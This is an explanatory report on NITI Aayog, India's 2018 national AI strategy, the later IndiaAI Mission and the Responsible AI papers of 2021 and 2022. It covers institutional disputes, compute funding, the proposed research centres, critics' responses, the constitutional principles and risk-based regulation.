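# NITI Aayog, India's National AI Strategy and the Responsible AI Papers

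## What NITI Aayog is and who makes AI policy in India

NITI Aayog, the National Institution for Transforming India, is the central government's policy think tank. The Cabinet created it in January 2015 to replace the Planning Commission, and the Prime Minister chairs it. In June 2018 it published India's first national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI), under the slogan #AIforAll. In 2021 and 2022 it published three papers on "responsible AI", the principles and safeguards that should govern the technology's use. NITI Aayog cannot put any of these documents into force. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) holds most of the legal authority over AI and most of the public money for it, and what became of NITI Aayog's proposals has depended heavily on that ministry's decisions.

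### From planning body to think tank

The Planning Commission, set up in March 1950, drew up India's five-year plans and had a large say in how the central government divided plan money among ministries and states. By 2015 the Cabinet considered this poorly suited to a more market-driven and more federal country. In the resolution that founded NITI Aayog, the Cabinet Secretariat (2015) warned that uniform central planning could create needless tension with the states, and called for a partnership with them instead of a one-way flow of policy from the centre. It also wanted to separate the "process" of governance from its "strategy". NITI Aayog was to supply the strategy, as "a directional and policy dynamo" giving technical and strategic advice to central and state governments.

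The resolution sets thirteen objectives, nearly all of them advisory. NITI Aayog is to design long-term policy frameworks, monitor and evaluate programmes, collect research on good governance, work with universities and other think tanks, and help with "technology upgradation". It is also to offer a platform where departments can settle issues that cut across them. It looks after national security interests in economic strategy only in areas that the government specifically refers to it.

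The Cabinet resolution that created NITI Aayog does not give it power to make law, issue regulations, license or penalise companies, or allocate funds. The Planning Commission could not legislate either, but ministries and states had reason to listen to it because it controlled plan funds. That control passed to the finance ministry. NITI Aayog also has no statute of its own, so the Cabinet can remake it with another resolution.

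The body does have high standing in government. The Prime Minister chairs it and appoints its vice-chairperson and its chief executive officer, who serves a fixed term with the rank of secretary, the top grade of the civil service. It also has full-time members, up to two part-time members from universities and research organisations, and up to four Union ministers who sit by virtue of their office. The Prime Minister can also invite outside specialists.

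The Governing Council sits above this working organisation and brings in the states. On 16 February 2015, the Cabinet Secretariat (2015) amended the council's membership. It now consists of the chief ministers of all states and of union territories with legislatures, and the lieutenant governors of the other union territories. A notification of the same day, the Cabinet Secretariat's *Composition of Governing Council of NITI Aayog* (2015), made the Prime Minister the council's chair and added NITI Aayog's vice-chairperson and members. NITI Aayog can therefore put proposals to every head of government in the country, though none is required to act on them.

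### The 2018 mandate and the standing of a "discussion paper"

NITI Aayog's role in AI began with one sentence in the budget speech of 1 February 2018. The finance minister, Arun Jaitley, told Parliament that the body would start a national programme to guide the country's work on AI, covering research and applications. He announced no funding for it in the speech. From the start, NITI Aayog shared the field with two departments that had programmes to run. In the next paragraph of the speech, Jaitley gave the Department of Science and Technology a separate mission on "cyber physical systems", with centres of excellence and with AI among its subjects. He also announced that he had doubled the allocation for Digital India, the programme that MeitY leads, to Rs 3,073 crore (a crore is ten million).

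NITI Aayog interpreted the mandate broadly. The entry *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* in the OECD's database of national AI policies lists three lines of work: trial projects to show what AI could do in various areas, a national strategy, and collaboration with outside experts. The strategy appeared four months after the speech.

NITI Aayog labelled that strategy a "discussion paper" and its 2021 responsible AI papers "approach documents". Neither label has a legal definition. A rule binds companies and citizens in India when a legislature enacts it, or when a ministry or regulator issues it under an Act. A Cabinet decision commits ministries to a programme and a budget. A discussion paper has neither effect; it presents a position that ministries, industry and the public are free to ignore. "Approach" may suggest something firmer to Indian readers, because the Planning Commission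 used to open each five-year plan with an approach paper that central ministers and chief ministers approved together. NITI Aayog's approach documents on AI had no such endorsement.

NITI Aayog's papers can still influence policy. A ministry can adopt a proposal, a regulator can borrow a principle, and officials drafting a later policy tend to start from existing text. But even a firmly worded recommendation becomes policy only when another body adopts it.

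### The division of labour with MeitY

MeitY is the body best placed to act on NITI Aayog's proposals. The government's rules on the allocation of business make it responsible for policy on information technology and the internet, and it administers the Information Technology Act of 2000. India has no single law on AI, as Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026) notes, and most regulation of AI tools and services still rests on the 2000 Act and the rules under it. Sectoral regulators cover their own industries, as the central bank does for lenders.

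The planning minister, not the minister in charge of digital policy, answered to Parliament for NITI Aayog's AI strategy. The Ministry of Planning's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) shows that in December 2019 two members of the lower house asked the planning minister how far NITI Aayog had carried out the strategy.

In 2019 the overlap turned into an open dispute. Jaitley had told NITI Aayog to "initiate" a national programme but had not said who would run it. *Finance ministry clears NITI Aayog's artificial intelligence proposal*, a September 2019 newspaper report by Roychoudhury and Alawadhi, described a long-standing quarrel between NITI Aayog and MeitY over which would lead the project, and said that it had delayed a planned national AI centre. NITI Aayog had asked for Rs 7,500 crore over three years. According to Global Government Forum's *Indian government intervenes in battle over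 AI roles*, the finance ministry's Expenditure Finance Committee, which appraises large spending proposals, cleared Rs 7,000 crore, while MeitY sent the same committee a rival proposal for Rs 400 crore.

The plan would have paid for five centres of research excellence, twenty centres for applying AI, and a shared cloud computing platform called AIRAWAT, all proposed in the 2018 strategy. MeitY held that a national AI mission was its responsibility and asked the finance ministry to step in. According to Entrackr, a NITI Aayog official replied that AI "cannot be a monopoly of one ministry" and that every department should adopt it. Both positions had some merit. AI does cut across health, farming, transport and education, which no single ministry controls, but the Cabinet had not designed NITI Aayog to run research centres or a computing platform.

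In October 2019 the government gave a four-member committee under K. VijayRaghavan, the principal scientific adviser, the task of removing duplication and settling each agency's role. Analytics India Magazine's *Will Another Committee Bring Clarity To India's AI Strategy?* lists NITI Aayog's chief executive and the secretary of the Department of Science and Technology among its members. The outcome, apparently reached in 2020, was that MeitY would implement the mission and NITI Aayog would help with planning and support, according to industry sources cited in *MeitY gets go ahead to implement national AI mission*. By then, a NITI Aayog official had told the Economic Times, in a report that Communications Today carried, that NITI Aayog had produced the strategy and does not, with a few exceptions, implement programmes.

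Nearly all of this comes from unnamed officials, and several of the reports repeat the Economic Times, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The sums and the committee are consistent across the accounts. The terms of the settlement are less certain, though the Cabinet's next big decision on AI fits them well.

### The IndiaAI Mission

That decision came in March 2024, when the Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission with an outlay of Rs 10,371.92 crore, or about 104 billion rupees. The money is to last five years. PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem* gives the job of running it to IndiaAI, a division of the Digital India Corporation, which is a company under MeitY. NITI Aayog does not appear in the announcement at all. The mission has seven components:

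| Component | What it is meant to provide |
|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | 10,000 or more graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models), through public-private partnership, and a marketplace for AI services |
| Innovation Centre | Indian-built large multimodal models, which handle several kinds of data such as text and images, and models for critical sectors |
| Datasets Platform | A single point of access to non-personal data for startups and researchers |
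| Application Development Initiative | AI tools for problems that ministries, states and other institutions put forward |
| FutureSkills | More AI courses up to doctoral level, and teaching labs in smaller cities |
| Startup Financing | Easier access to funds for AI startups |
| Safe & Trusted AI | Responsible AI projects, Indian-made tools, self-assessment checklists and governance frameworks |

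Only the last of these directly addresses the subject of NITI Aayog's responsible AI papers. Compute takes the largest share of the money. Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, a policy research centre, puts compute subsidies at over 40 per cent of the total (cited in Sahdev, 2026, *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*).

Private companies, not the government, own most of the chips. They bid to supply computing time, and the lowest bid for each type of chip sets a benchmark price. Ten companies passed the first round, offering 18,693 GPUs in total. By December 2025 the PIB, the government's press office, was reporting 38,000, nearly four times the original target. The benchmark averaged about Rs 115 per GPU-hour after three rounds of bidding. Indian startups and researchers pay less, around Rs 65 by Sahdev's figure, because the mission subsidises them.

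Other results are more modest. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) summarised in August a government reply to Parliament that reported 20 proposals for Indian foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many uses). The models already released include two from Sarvam AI, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Public institutions had put 20 AI tools into use, and work had begun on 22 of the 58 approved AI centres of excellence.

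Demand for the chips has lagged behind supply. The same reply lists 237 projects with subsidised computing time totalling 9.3 million GPU-hours. Spread over 38,000 GPUs, that is about ten days of continuous use each, although the total may leave out time that the government granted separately to developers of foundation models. One official told Business Standard that uptake in India was insufficient, and that suppliers should therefore be free to sell to customers anywhere in the world at commercial rates (*Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms*, 2026). The government is nonetheless seeking 10,000 more GPUs, and this time it will guarantee suppliers up to five years of use.

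Sahdev concludes, more harshly, that the mission subsidises the one input whose price is falling anyway and neglects data in India's many languages, which nobody else will collect. The weak uptake gives this some support, but it could equally mean that Indian developers need more time, as the officials are counting on.

MeitY has become the coordinator of AI policy as well as its main funder. Early in 2026 it set up the Artificial Intelligence Governance and Economic Group, an inter-ministerial body meant to align ministries, departments and sectoral regulators. The Cabinet made settling questions between departments one of NITI Aayog's tasks in 2015, but MeitY's group now does this for AI.

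It is unclear whether the group's work will end in legislation. In April, Aryan (2026) reported in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* that the group would argue for a unified legal framework covering developers of large language models, among others. On 8 October, the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, seemed less keen on legislation. He promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within 30 days but said that a law alone could not regulate AI and that industry would have to do most of the work. The paper missed that deadline, and the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models as the reason (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 6 December 2026).

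### Terms and documents

Most of the AI that NITI Aayog was considering in 2018 was very different from "advanced AI models", and three terms help explain the difference. Narrow AI is built for a specific task or a small set of tasks, such as finding signs of disease in a scan. General AI, often called AGI, can do a wide range of tasks in a wide range of settings, as people can. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, whether or not they count as general AI.

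The main documents, in order of publication, are these:

- June 2018: *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, NITI Aayog's discussion paper
- February 2021: Part 1 of NITI Aayog's responsible AI approach document, on principles
- August 2021: Part 2, on putting the principles into practice
- November 2022: NITI Aayog's third responsible AI paper, which applies the principles to facial recognition
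- November 2025: *India AI Governance Guidelines*, from MeitY

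## The 2018 National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence

NITI Aayog's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, published on 4 June 2018, is mainly an argument about where the state should step in. NITI Aayog saw the AI of the day as an addition to existing work, such as driving or sowing, and asked which uses India needed but companies would not pay for. It chose five sectors and proposed new research centres, a shared computing platform and a market for data. It gave cost ranges for some of these proposals, but no total and no plan for carrying them out.

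### Three aims and a borrowed growth figure

The slogan #AIforAll covers three aims: economic growth, social benefit, and a role for India as an AI "garage" for the developing world. The garage idea is that poor countries share many of India's problems, so a tool refined by Indian developers, such as one for detecting tuberculosis early, could then be used in South-East Asia or Africa. NITI Aayog estimated that a solution for India would serve at least 40 per cent of the world, and that Indian IT companies could deliver it because they had long sold services abroad.

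The strategy's case for growth depends on one estimate, that AI would raise India's annual growth rate by 1.3 percentage points by 2035. It would do so by automating complex physical tasks, freeing workers for the parts of their jobs where they add most value, and spreading innovations from one industry to the next. The estimate comes from *Rewire for Growth*, a report by the consultancy Accenture, and NITI Aayog added neither a range nor a calculation of its own. Anna Roy, the official in charge, repeated the figure in her introduction to NITI Aayog's *AIRAWAT* (2020), the follow-up paper on the computing platform, and wrote that the strategy had "highlighted" it. *AIRAWAT* names Accenture only on the next page, where it cites the same source's estimate that AI would add 957 billion dollars to the economy in 2035.

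Accenture also helped to produce the strategy. NITI Aayog thanks it for a "special contribution", and thanks Nvidia, Intel, IBM, McKinsey, the IT industry association NASSCOM and several researchers for theirs. McKinsey supplied the technical appendix on machine learning and the review of other countries' strategies, and the specification for AIRAWAT includes a credit to Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Four NITI Aayog staff wrote the strategy, so it is not surprising that they sought outside expertise, which they disclosed. But several of the helpers stood to gain from a large public AI programme, so the growth figure deserves the same caution as any seller's forecast.

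### Why these five sectors

NITI Aayog chose health care, agriculture, education, smart cities and infrastructure, and transport. It passed over banking and manufacturing because they were already ahead in using AI. Companies adopt AI where it is profitable, and a McKinsey survey showed that the sectors already using it most also planned the largest further investments, so the market alone would widen the gap. Agriculture came in the bottom third of 19 sectors in another McKinsey ranking of AI's potential value, yet it employed 49 per cent of India's workforce. Much of the benefit of better farming or earlier diagnosis goes to people other than the investor (economists call this an externality), so private investment alone will be too low. In June 2018, Roy told FactorDaily, a technology news site, that in such sectors "we cannot depend on private motive to deploy AI".

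The reasoning is strongest in the health chapter. India had more than a million new cancer cases a year and fewer than 500 expert cancer pathologists. Software could help general pathologists make good diagnoses, but only if someone first assembled a large collection of expertly labelled tissue images. No single hospital had much reason to build such a collection, and NITI Aayog was preparing a programme to do so. It was also working with Microsoft and the device maker Forus Health on screening for diabetic eye disease, and with IBM on a model to predict crop yields in ten poor districts.

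Evidence that such tools worked was weaker. In the best farming example, Microsoft and the crop research institute ICRISAT sent farmers text messages telling them when to sow. The service reached more than 3,000 farmers in 2017, and yields rose by 10 to 30 per cent. But NITI Aayog does not mention a comparison group, and a good monsoon could also raise yields.

Transport fits the market-failure argument less well because, by NITI Aayog's own account, most of the large AI investments of the previous two years had gone into autonomous vehicles. It argued that driverless cars made no economic sense in India, where drivers cost little, but that systems to assist drivers could cut road deaths (146,133 in 2015) and earn export income. Reducing road deaths is a good reason for public action, but earning export income is an ordinary industrial policy goal that would have justified including manufacturing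 as well.

### The late mover and the barriers

On technology, NITI Aayog thought India was some way from producing pioneering AI, so it wanted the country to use its late-mover advantage by adapting others' inventions to Indian needs while building up its own research capacity. India was starting from a low base. By one count, 386 of the world's 22,000 AI researchers with doctorates were in India, and leading academics told NITI Aayog that fewer than 50 people in the country were doing serious AI research. About 22 per cent of Indian firms used AI in any business process. Indian AI startups raised $87 million in 2017, compared with $28 billion in China.

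Elsewhere in the paper, NITI Aayog warns that countries that wait a few years to adopt a strategy will probably never catch up. This is consistent with the late-mover argument only if that argument describes India's existing position rather than recommending delay. The late-mover argument is also much stronger for applications, which can build on published methods, than for basic research, where followers get little credit.

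The summary of the strategy lists five barriers:

- too little expertise in AI research and its application
- poor access to usable data
- high costs and low awareness among possible users
- weak privacy and security rules, including no formal standard for making data anonymous
- too little collaboration

The main text lists six barriers to AI adoption. It separates weak research from the shortage of skilled people, adds an "unattractive" intellectual property regime, and leaves out the lack of collaboration. The strategy's proposals address both versions of the list.

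### The proposed institutions

For research, NITI Aayog reduced the four kinds of centre in an earlier government plan to two. One kind, the Centres of Research Excellence (COREs), would do basic research at leading institutes such as the Indian Institute of Science and the top Indian Institutes of Technology. Each would cost 50 to 100 crore rupees and focus on one or more areas, such as robotics, computer vision, explainable AI, learning from small data sets, and general AI. Generous pay and facilities would draw Indian academics back from abroad, and fellowships would keep doctoral students in India.

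International Centres for Transformational AI (ICTAIs) would turn that research into products for the five sectors. Industry would lead these much larger centres, each with seed funding of 200 to 500 crore over five years. A corporate partner would share each centre's cost, could take a stake in it, and would receive access to good training data and computing power. A company called ICTAI Inc., with a majority of independent private-sector managers, would choose the centres and run its own "moonshot" projects. The model was DARPA, the American defence research agency, which hires small teams for fixed terms and lets them fail.

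The strategy does not set the number of centres. At the rates it gives for each centre, the five COREs and twenty ICTAIs in NITI Aayog's 2019 plan would cost between Rs 4,250 crore and Rs 10,500 crore, nearly all of it for the ICTAIs. The request for Rs 7,500 crore is near the middle of that range, but it also had to cover computing, and companies were supposed to pay part of the centres' cost.

Both kinds of centre would share AIRAWAT (AI Research, Analytics and Knowledge Assimilation Platform), a cloud facility of 100 "AI petaflops" modelled on Japan's ABCI supercomputer. A fast national research network would connect it to the centres. One petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second. AI petaflops count calculations on shorter, less precise numbers than supercomputer rankings use, so the same machine scores far higher in AI petaflops. The lower precision is good enough for training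 neural networks.

The National AI Marketplace was the most unusual proposal. NITI Aayog thought that a few large companies held most of the usable data, and that small firms could not find out what data was worth or whom to buy it from. A diagnostic clinic, for example, might hold thousands of scans but have no AI staff, while a startup had the staff and no scans. The marketplace would have three parts:

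| Part | What people would trade | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Raw data sets, with permissions and a record of ownership | Buyers can copy data and resell it |
| Annotation | The work of labelling images, text and speech | Untrained workers make mistakes, which matter most in medicine |
| Models | Trained AI models for common tasks such as transcription | Someone must keep checking quality |

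Owners would not hand their data to a central store, so NITI Aayog favoured a decentralised exchange using blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. It wrote that government was not equipped to build such marketplaces and should write the rules for private operators, but in the next paragraph it said that government might start building the platform itself. Annotation could also provide work on a large scale for people who lost jobs to automation.

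### Fairness, transparency and privacy

The ethics chapter pointed out that human decisions are biased too. NITI Aayog thought that passing some of them to algorithms might reduce discrimination, but that AI should still meet much higher standards than people do. It rejected the belief, which it considered common among developers, that data-based decisions are neutral, because data can carry old prejudices forward. Its modest remedy, until researchers found something better, was for developers to look for bias in each application, assess its effect and reduce it.

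On transparency, NITI Aayog wanted "explainability", an account of why a system reached its decision. It did not want companies to publish their code, which few customers could read. It also saw a risk in transparency, because people who know exactly what an algorithm measures may change their behaviour to game it.

The privacy proposals are more concrete. India had no general data protection law in 2018, and a committee under the retired judge B. N. Srikrishna was drafting one. NITI Aayog endorsed the committee's seven principles, which include informed consent, collecting no more data than necessary, and deterrent penalties. It also proposed sector-specific rules, regular comparison with European law, self-regulation by developers, and public education about consent. It called for research into methods such as differential privacy, which limits what anyone can learn about a single person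 from the results of an analysis, whatever else they already know. Each research centre would have an ethics council, and the councils would together set standard practice.

Roy was more guarded when she spoke to FactorDaily. She said ethics and privacy had to be balanced against opening up government data, and that "we don't want privacy to be over hyped" to the point where data went unused.

### The critics and the missing costs

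Two digital rights organisations published detailed responses soon after the strategy. *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper* (Abraham, Hickok and colleagues, 2018) came from the Centre for Internet and Society, a research organisation, and *Welcome AI!* came from SFLC.in, a legal advocacy group. Both organisations welcomed the strategy as a step forward but objected most strongly to its plans for cities.

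NITI Aayog recommended "sophisticated surveillance systems" to track people's movements, along with software to scan social media for possible threats to public order. It cited a 27 per cent fall in crime in the city of Surat after such systems were introduced, without considering other causes. Abraham and colleagues argued that watching everyone conflicts with the principle that police need reasonable suspicion of a particular person. SFLC.in wanted privacy and data protection settled before any city tried to predict crowd behaviour. The strategy's text supports this criticism, since its privacy chapter covers companies and their customers but not state surveillance.

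Abraham and colleagues also found the treatment of fairness too thin. They listed tools a regulator could use, such as certification and assessments of discriminatory impact, and noted that NITI Aayog had proposed none of them. They objected to the description of India as an "ideal test-bed" because the country would be trying out new technology on its citizens before it had a privacy law. They also regretted that the strategy left out defence and disabled people, whom a commerce ministry task force on AI had made a priority earlier that year. Some of their complaints go too far. They wrote that NITI Aayog did not discuss collecting less data or engage with a right to an explanation, but the strategy briefly mentions both.

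NITI Aayog wanted stronger intellectual property protection for AI, but Indian law excludes algorithms and computer programs as such from patents. SFLC.in feared that if Parliament lifted the exclusion, large companies would file first and small ones would face many overlapping patent claims. NITI Aayog had asked only for a task force to look into the rules, so SFLC.in was objecting to where the policy might lead more than to a specific proposal.

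SFLC.in's broadest criticism was that the strategy had no mechanism for carrying out its goals and did not address whether India could afford them. It found intelligent tutoring software far-fetched when many public schools lacked basic computing equipment. NITI Aayog's chief executive, Amitabh Kant, had written in the introduction that the paper "consciously avoided" execution and financial implications because these needed wider consultation and consensus. Roy gave FactorDaily the same reason and added that health and education are state matters, so nothing could happen without the states.

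That is a reasonable defence of the missing total. It would be stronger if NITI Aayog had invited public comment, but Abraham and colleagues pointed out that it had not. The defence also doesn't explain why the table of actions at the end of the strategy assigns most tasks simply to "government". Abraham and colleagues suggested setting out what each department should do, which NITI Aayog and MeitY were quarrelling over the following year.

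### What happened to AIRAWAT

AIRAWAT has the clearest later history of the strategy's proposals. When the finance ministry's spending committee cleared the funding in 2019, an official quoted by Analytics India Magazine expected the Cabinet to approve the programme soon, with NITI Aayog in charge, but the dispute with MeitY got in the way.

In January 2020, while responsibility for the mission was still in question, NITI Aayog published its detailed case for the platform. India then had two of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, down from five eighteen months earlier. Its existing supercomputers had no spare capacity and were designed for jobs like weather modelling, which write large amounts of data, while AI training mostly reads the same data repeatedly. NITI Aayog compared four options and chose a single new central facility, because small scattered machines would duplicate costs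 and commercial clouds such as Amazon's raised concerns about data sharing and unpredictable bills. It wanted the government to pay and an inter-ministerial task force to take charge.

The paper most often compares shared computing with UPI, the public payments system on which banks and startups had built popular services. The comparison is weaker than it looks because one more payment on UPI costs almost nothing, while an hour of computing used by one laboratory is unavailable to any other. Unlike a payments standard, a shared computer therefore needs rationing and constant new investment.

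MeitY eventually paid for a smaller first stage. According to IndiaAI, the government's AI portal, this was a "proof of concept" of 200 AI petaflops that the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), a public research body, installed in Pune. That was twice the capacity proposed in 2018. BW Businessworld's *C-DAC’s AI Supercomputer ‘AIRAWAT’ Ranks 75th In Top 500 Supercomputing List* reported that C-DAC joined it to its existing machine, PARAM Siddhi-AI, for a combined peak of 410 AI petaflops.

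The June 2023 ranking in that headline belongs to the combined system. TOP500's *Center for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC)* gives its measured speed as 8.5 petaflops on the stricter test that the ranking uses. PARAM Siddhi-AI had reached 4.6 petaflops on its own in 2020, so roughly half of the combined machine was not new. Both run on Nvidia chips, as did 133 of the 145 systems with accelerator chips in the November 2019 ranking. Almost any buyer would therefore have chosen Nvidia, even if the company had not helped draft the specification.

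MeitY expected AIRAWAT to grow to 1,000 AI petaflops, according to Computer Weekly. The rankings show no sign of it. The listed speed has stayed the same while faster machines have overtaken it:

| TOP500 list | Rank of AIRAWAT with PARAM Siddhi-AI |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | 75 |
| June 2024 | 110 |
| June 2025 | 162 |
| November 2025 | 188 |
| June 2026 | 211 |

By then a private Indian company had a system about ten times as fast. TOP500's *Shakti Cloud, Yotta Data Services Private Limited* lists it at 84.3 petaflops and ranks it 32nd in June 2026. The IndiaAI Mission uses private suppliers, which makes it closer to the commercial cloud that NITI Aayog rejected in 2020 than to the central public facility the agency chose. The mission still aims to provide cheap access to people outside the top institutes, and it works on a far larger scale than AIRAWAT ever did.

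### The other proposals

The research centres are harder to trace. Digital India's *POC for AI Research Analytics and Knowledge Dissemination (AIRAWAT)*, an official account of the project, still describes the platform as connecting all COREs and ICTAIs, though the I in ICTAI now stands for "Indian" instead of "International". NITI Aayog's design therefore survived the transfer to MeitY, at least in official language, but this does not show that any centre opened under either name. It is also unclear whether any of the AI centres of excellence that the government has since approved, or any ethics councils they have, derive from the 2018 plan.

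The IndiaAI Mission's datasets platform and its marketplace for AI services are counterparts to parts of the marketplace. The datasets platform is much simpler than a decentralised exchange where clinics sell scans, and it avoids the hardest privacy problem by leaving out personal data. SFLC.in had insisted in 2018 that a robust data protection law should come before any national data market. Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023, seven months before the Cabinet approved the mission.

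## The Responsible AI papers of 2021 and 2022

In the ethics chapter of its 2018 strategy, NITI Aayog asked developers to look for bias and left much of the rest to future ethics councils. In 2019 it began consultations with the World Economic Forum on a fuller approach. Part 1 of the Responsible AI papers sets out seven principles, Part 2 proposes ways to apply them, and the third paper tests them on facial recognition at airports. The papers give detailed advice to departments and companies that want to use AI carefully, but contain little that would compel others to do so.

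### Risks to individuals and to society

NITI Aayog's *Approach Document for India Part 1* (2021) sorts the risks of AI by whom they affect. "Systems considerations" arise from how a particular system is designed or deployed, and they affect people who interact with it or are subject to its decisions. "Societal considerations" arise from the wider use of AI and can affect people who never interact with the system. NITI Aayog limited both categories to narrow AI.

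There are seven systems considerations:

- whether anyone understands the system well enough to deploy it safely
- whether people can find out why it made a particular decision
- whether it treats similar people consistently
- whether its mistakes shut people out of services or benefits
- who is accountable for its decisions
- risks to privacy
- risks to security

An image classifier trained to distinguish wolves from huskies illustrates the problem of understanding. It did well enough on test pictures, but researchers found that it relied on the background rather than the animal, so it would fail in other surroundings. NITI Aayog illustrated the problem of accountability with the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was hit by an Uber test car in self-driving mode in Arizona in 2018. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but did not recognise her as a pedestrian, the safety driver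 was looking at a phone, and Uber's managers rarely checked on their drivers, so it was hard to say who was liable.

The societal considerations, job losses and malicious psychological profiling, take up two pages, compared with fifteen for the other group. The example given of profiling is Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy at the centre of a 2018 scandal. About 270,000 people installed a Facebook quiz app that gathered data on up to 87 million users, 562,455 of them in India. On jobs, NITI Aayog mainly proposed more research, along with lifelong training and protection for gig workers.

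### From the Constitution to seven principles

Many governments and companies had published AI principles by 2021, and Part 1 covers similar themes. NITI Aayog gave these themes an Indian legal basis in "constitutional morality". Indian courts use this term for the values behind the Constitution's text, including respect for a diverse society, and they place those values above popular morality when a majority threatens a minority's basic rights. NITI Aayog took the idea from two cases on the criminalisation of gay sex, Naz Foundation and Navtej Johar. It credited both to the Supreme Court, but the Delhi High Court decided Naz Foundation in 2009. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 2013, then reached the same result as Naz Foundation in Navtej Johar in 2018.

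NITI Aayog also matched the risks to particular articles of the Constitution. Article 14 guarantees equality before the law. Articles 15 and 16 prohibit discrimination on grounds such as religion, caste and sex, though Article 15 allows special help for disadvantaged groups. Article 21 protects life and liberty, and courts have read rights to health care and privacy into it. Article 38 directs the state to reduce inequalities of income and opportunity. For transparency and accountability, NITI Aayog relied on the Supreme Court's interpretation of the Constitution rather than on a single article.

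| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Safety and reliability | AI works as intended throughout its life, with monitoring, safeguards, and care and compensation for unexpected harm |
| Equality | People in the same circumstances, so far as these matter to the decision, receive the same treatment |
| Inclusivity and non-discrimination | No qualified person loses an opportunity because of their identity, and anyone can afford to challenge an adverse decision |
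| Privacy and security | Training data stay private and secure, and only authorised people have access to them |
| Transparency | Developers record how the system works and open it to outside audit as far as possible |
| Accountability | Everyone who designs, develops or deploys the system answers for their actions, assesses its risks, and sets up audits and a complaints procedure |
| Protection and reinforcement of positive human values | AI promotes positive human values and does not disturb social harmony |

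This constitutional basis is stronger for government uses of AI than for private ones. Fundamental rights mainly bind the state, so a person who loses a public benefit because of an algorithm has a constitutional claim that a customer of a private lender usually lacks. Courts cannot enforce Article 38, which Part 1 wrongly lists as a fundamental right.

The principle on human values is the vaguest. Part 1 states it in a single sentence and defines neither "positive human values" nor "social harmony". The principle also fits poorly with constitutional morality, which exists to protect minorities from majority disapproval. An AI service that helped couples marry across caste lines would disturb harmony in some communities, but the Constitution would protect the couples. NITI Aayog's *Responsible AI for All* (2022), the facial recognition paper, narrows the principle to preventing harmful profiling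 and uses that violate fundamental rights. This version is easier to apply, but it overlaps so much with privacy and non-discrimination that it adds little to them.

An appendix to Part 1 turns the principles into a self-assessment guide with eight stages, from defining the problem to monitoring the system after launch. It advises developers, for example, to record error rates for different groups and to give people an accessible way to complain, ideally at no cost. The guide is voluntary, and its users do not have to show their answers to anyone.

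### The health-insurance example

The most useful case in Part 1 is about fraud detection. The National Health Authority runs PM-JAY, a public insurance scheme that pays hospitals directly so that patients don't pay for treatment. The authority uses AI to flag suspicious claims, and a state anti-fraud unit receives the reasons for each flag and investigates. The patient is still treated without delay, but the hospital isn't paid until the unit has resolved its queries.

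In an invented example, 1 per cent of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and the software catches 90 per cent of these but also flags 5 per cent of honest claims. It catches 90 of the 100 frauds and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 honest claims, so only 90 of its 585 flags, or about 15 per cent, are correct. If a flag stopped treatment, more than five honest patients would go without care for every fraud caught.

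The software in this example still classifies 95 per cent of all claims correctly, but software that never flagged anything would classify 99 per cent correctly. This is why NITI Aayog warned that a system can have high accuracy and fail on other measures. Catching every fraud would raise the share of flags that are correct to only 17 per cent, while cutting wrong flags from 5 to 1 per cent of honest claims would raise it to 48 per cent.

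The authority wrote this concern into its tender, reserving 8 per cent of the bid score for a system's ability to learn from feedback, reduce false positives and handle errors. It also tied part of the supplier's fee to the "ratio of true positive cases to the total amount of cases". This penalises false alarms if "cases" means flagged claims, but only rewards catching more fraud if it means all claims. The authority also set a minimum for the number and value of frauds found, so a supplier could not do well by flagging only the most obvious ones.

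The design moves the cost of a mistake from the patient to the hospital, which can usually bear it better. But a hospital that often had to wait for payment might become reluctant to treat insured patients. Part 1 does not discuss this possibility.

### Risk-based regulation

The second part of *Approach Document for India* (Satish and Syal, 2021) recommended that regulation grow stricter as the potential for harm grows. Its wording closely follows that of Germany's Data Ethics Commission, which it cites in an appendix. To judge the risk, a regulator should look at the whole arrangement, including the people who design and operate the system, not just the software.

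In practice this would mean treating uses differently according to their risk. Where AI could violate fundamental rights or is very likely to cause harm, the government should consider closer scrutiny and compulsory safeguards. Where the risk is low, it should let companies regulate themselves, though people would still need somewhere to complain. Where the risk is unknown, regulators could use a sandbox, a supervised trial that lets a company test a product on a small scale, sometimes under lighter rules. Sectoral regulators would stay in charge of their own industries. Legislation could come later, as high-risk uses matured. Satish and Syal gave predictive policing as an example, because the law on electronic evidence did not cover its algorithms.

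The scheme has two large gaps. First, Part 2 describes the European Union's proposed AI law of April 2021, which would ban some uses outright, but proposes no bans for India. Second, it defines risk inconsistently, tying regulation to the "likelihood of harm" in one place and the "potential for harm" in another. A failure that is very unlikely but would hurt millions of people ranks low on the first measure and high on the second. Australia's framework, which Satish and Syal summarise, avoids this problem by combining probability with consequences.

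The principles in Part 1 are voluntary, and Satish and Syal proposed two ways to make them compulsory. The government could require responsible AI practices from everyone who sells it AI, which would also create a market for such practices, or it could require them for high-risk uses, whoever the user is. The first is more practical, since a government can set conditions for what it buys without a new law. But Satish and Syal warned that "adding more regulatory layers" to India's slow procurement system would be counterproductive. They favoured model tender documents that set out, among other things, who is liable if a system breaches the principles.

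### The Council for Ethics and Technology

To guide all this, Part 2 proposed a Council for Ethics and Technology (CET), an independent advisory body covering the whole digital sector. AI works alongside other technologies, such as networked sensors and virtual reality, that raise ethical problems of their own. The members would include:

- experts in computer science and AI, law, the relevant sectors, and the humanities and social sciences
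- experts in the environment, national security and cybersecurity
- representatives of civil society, industry and the bodies that set technical standards

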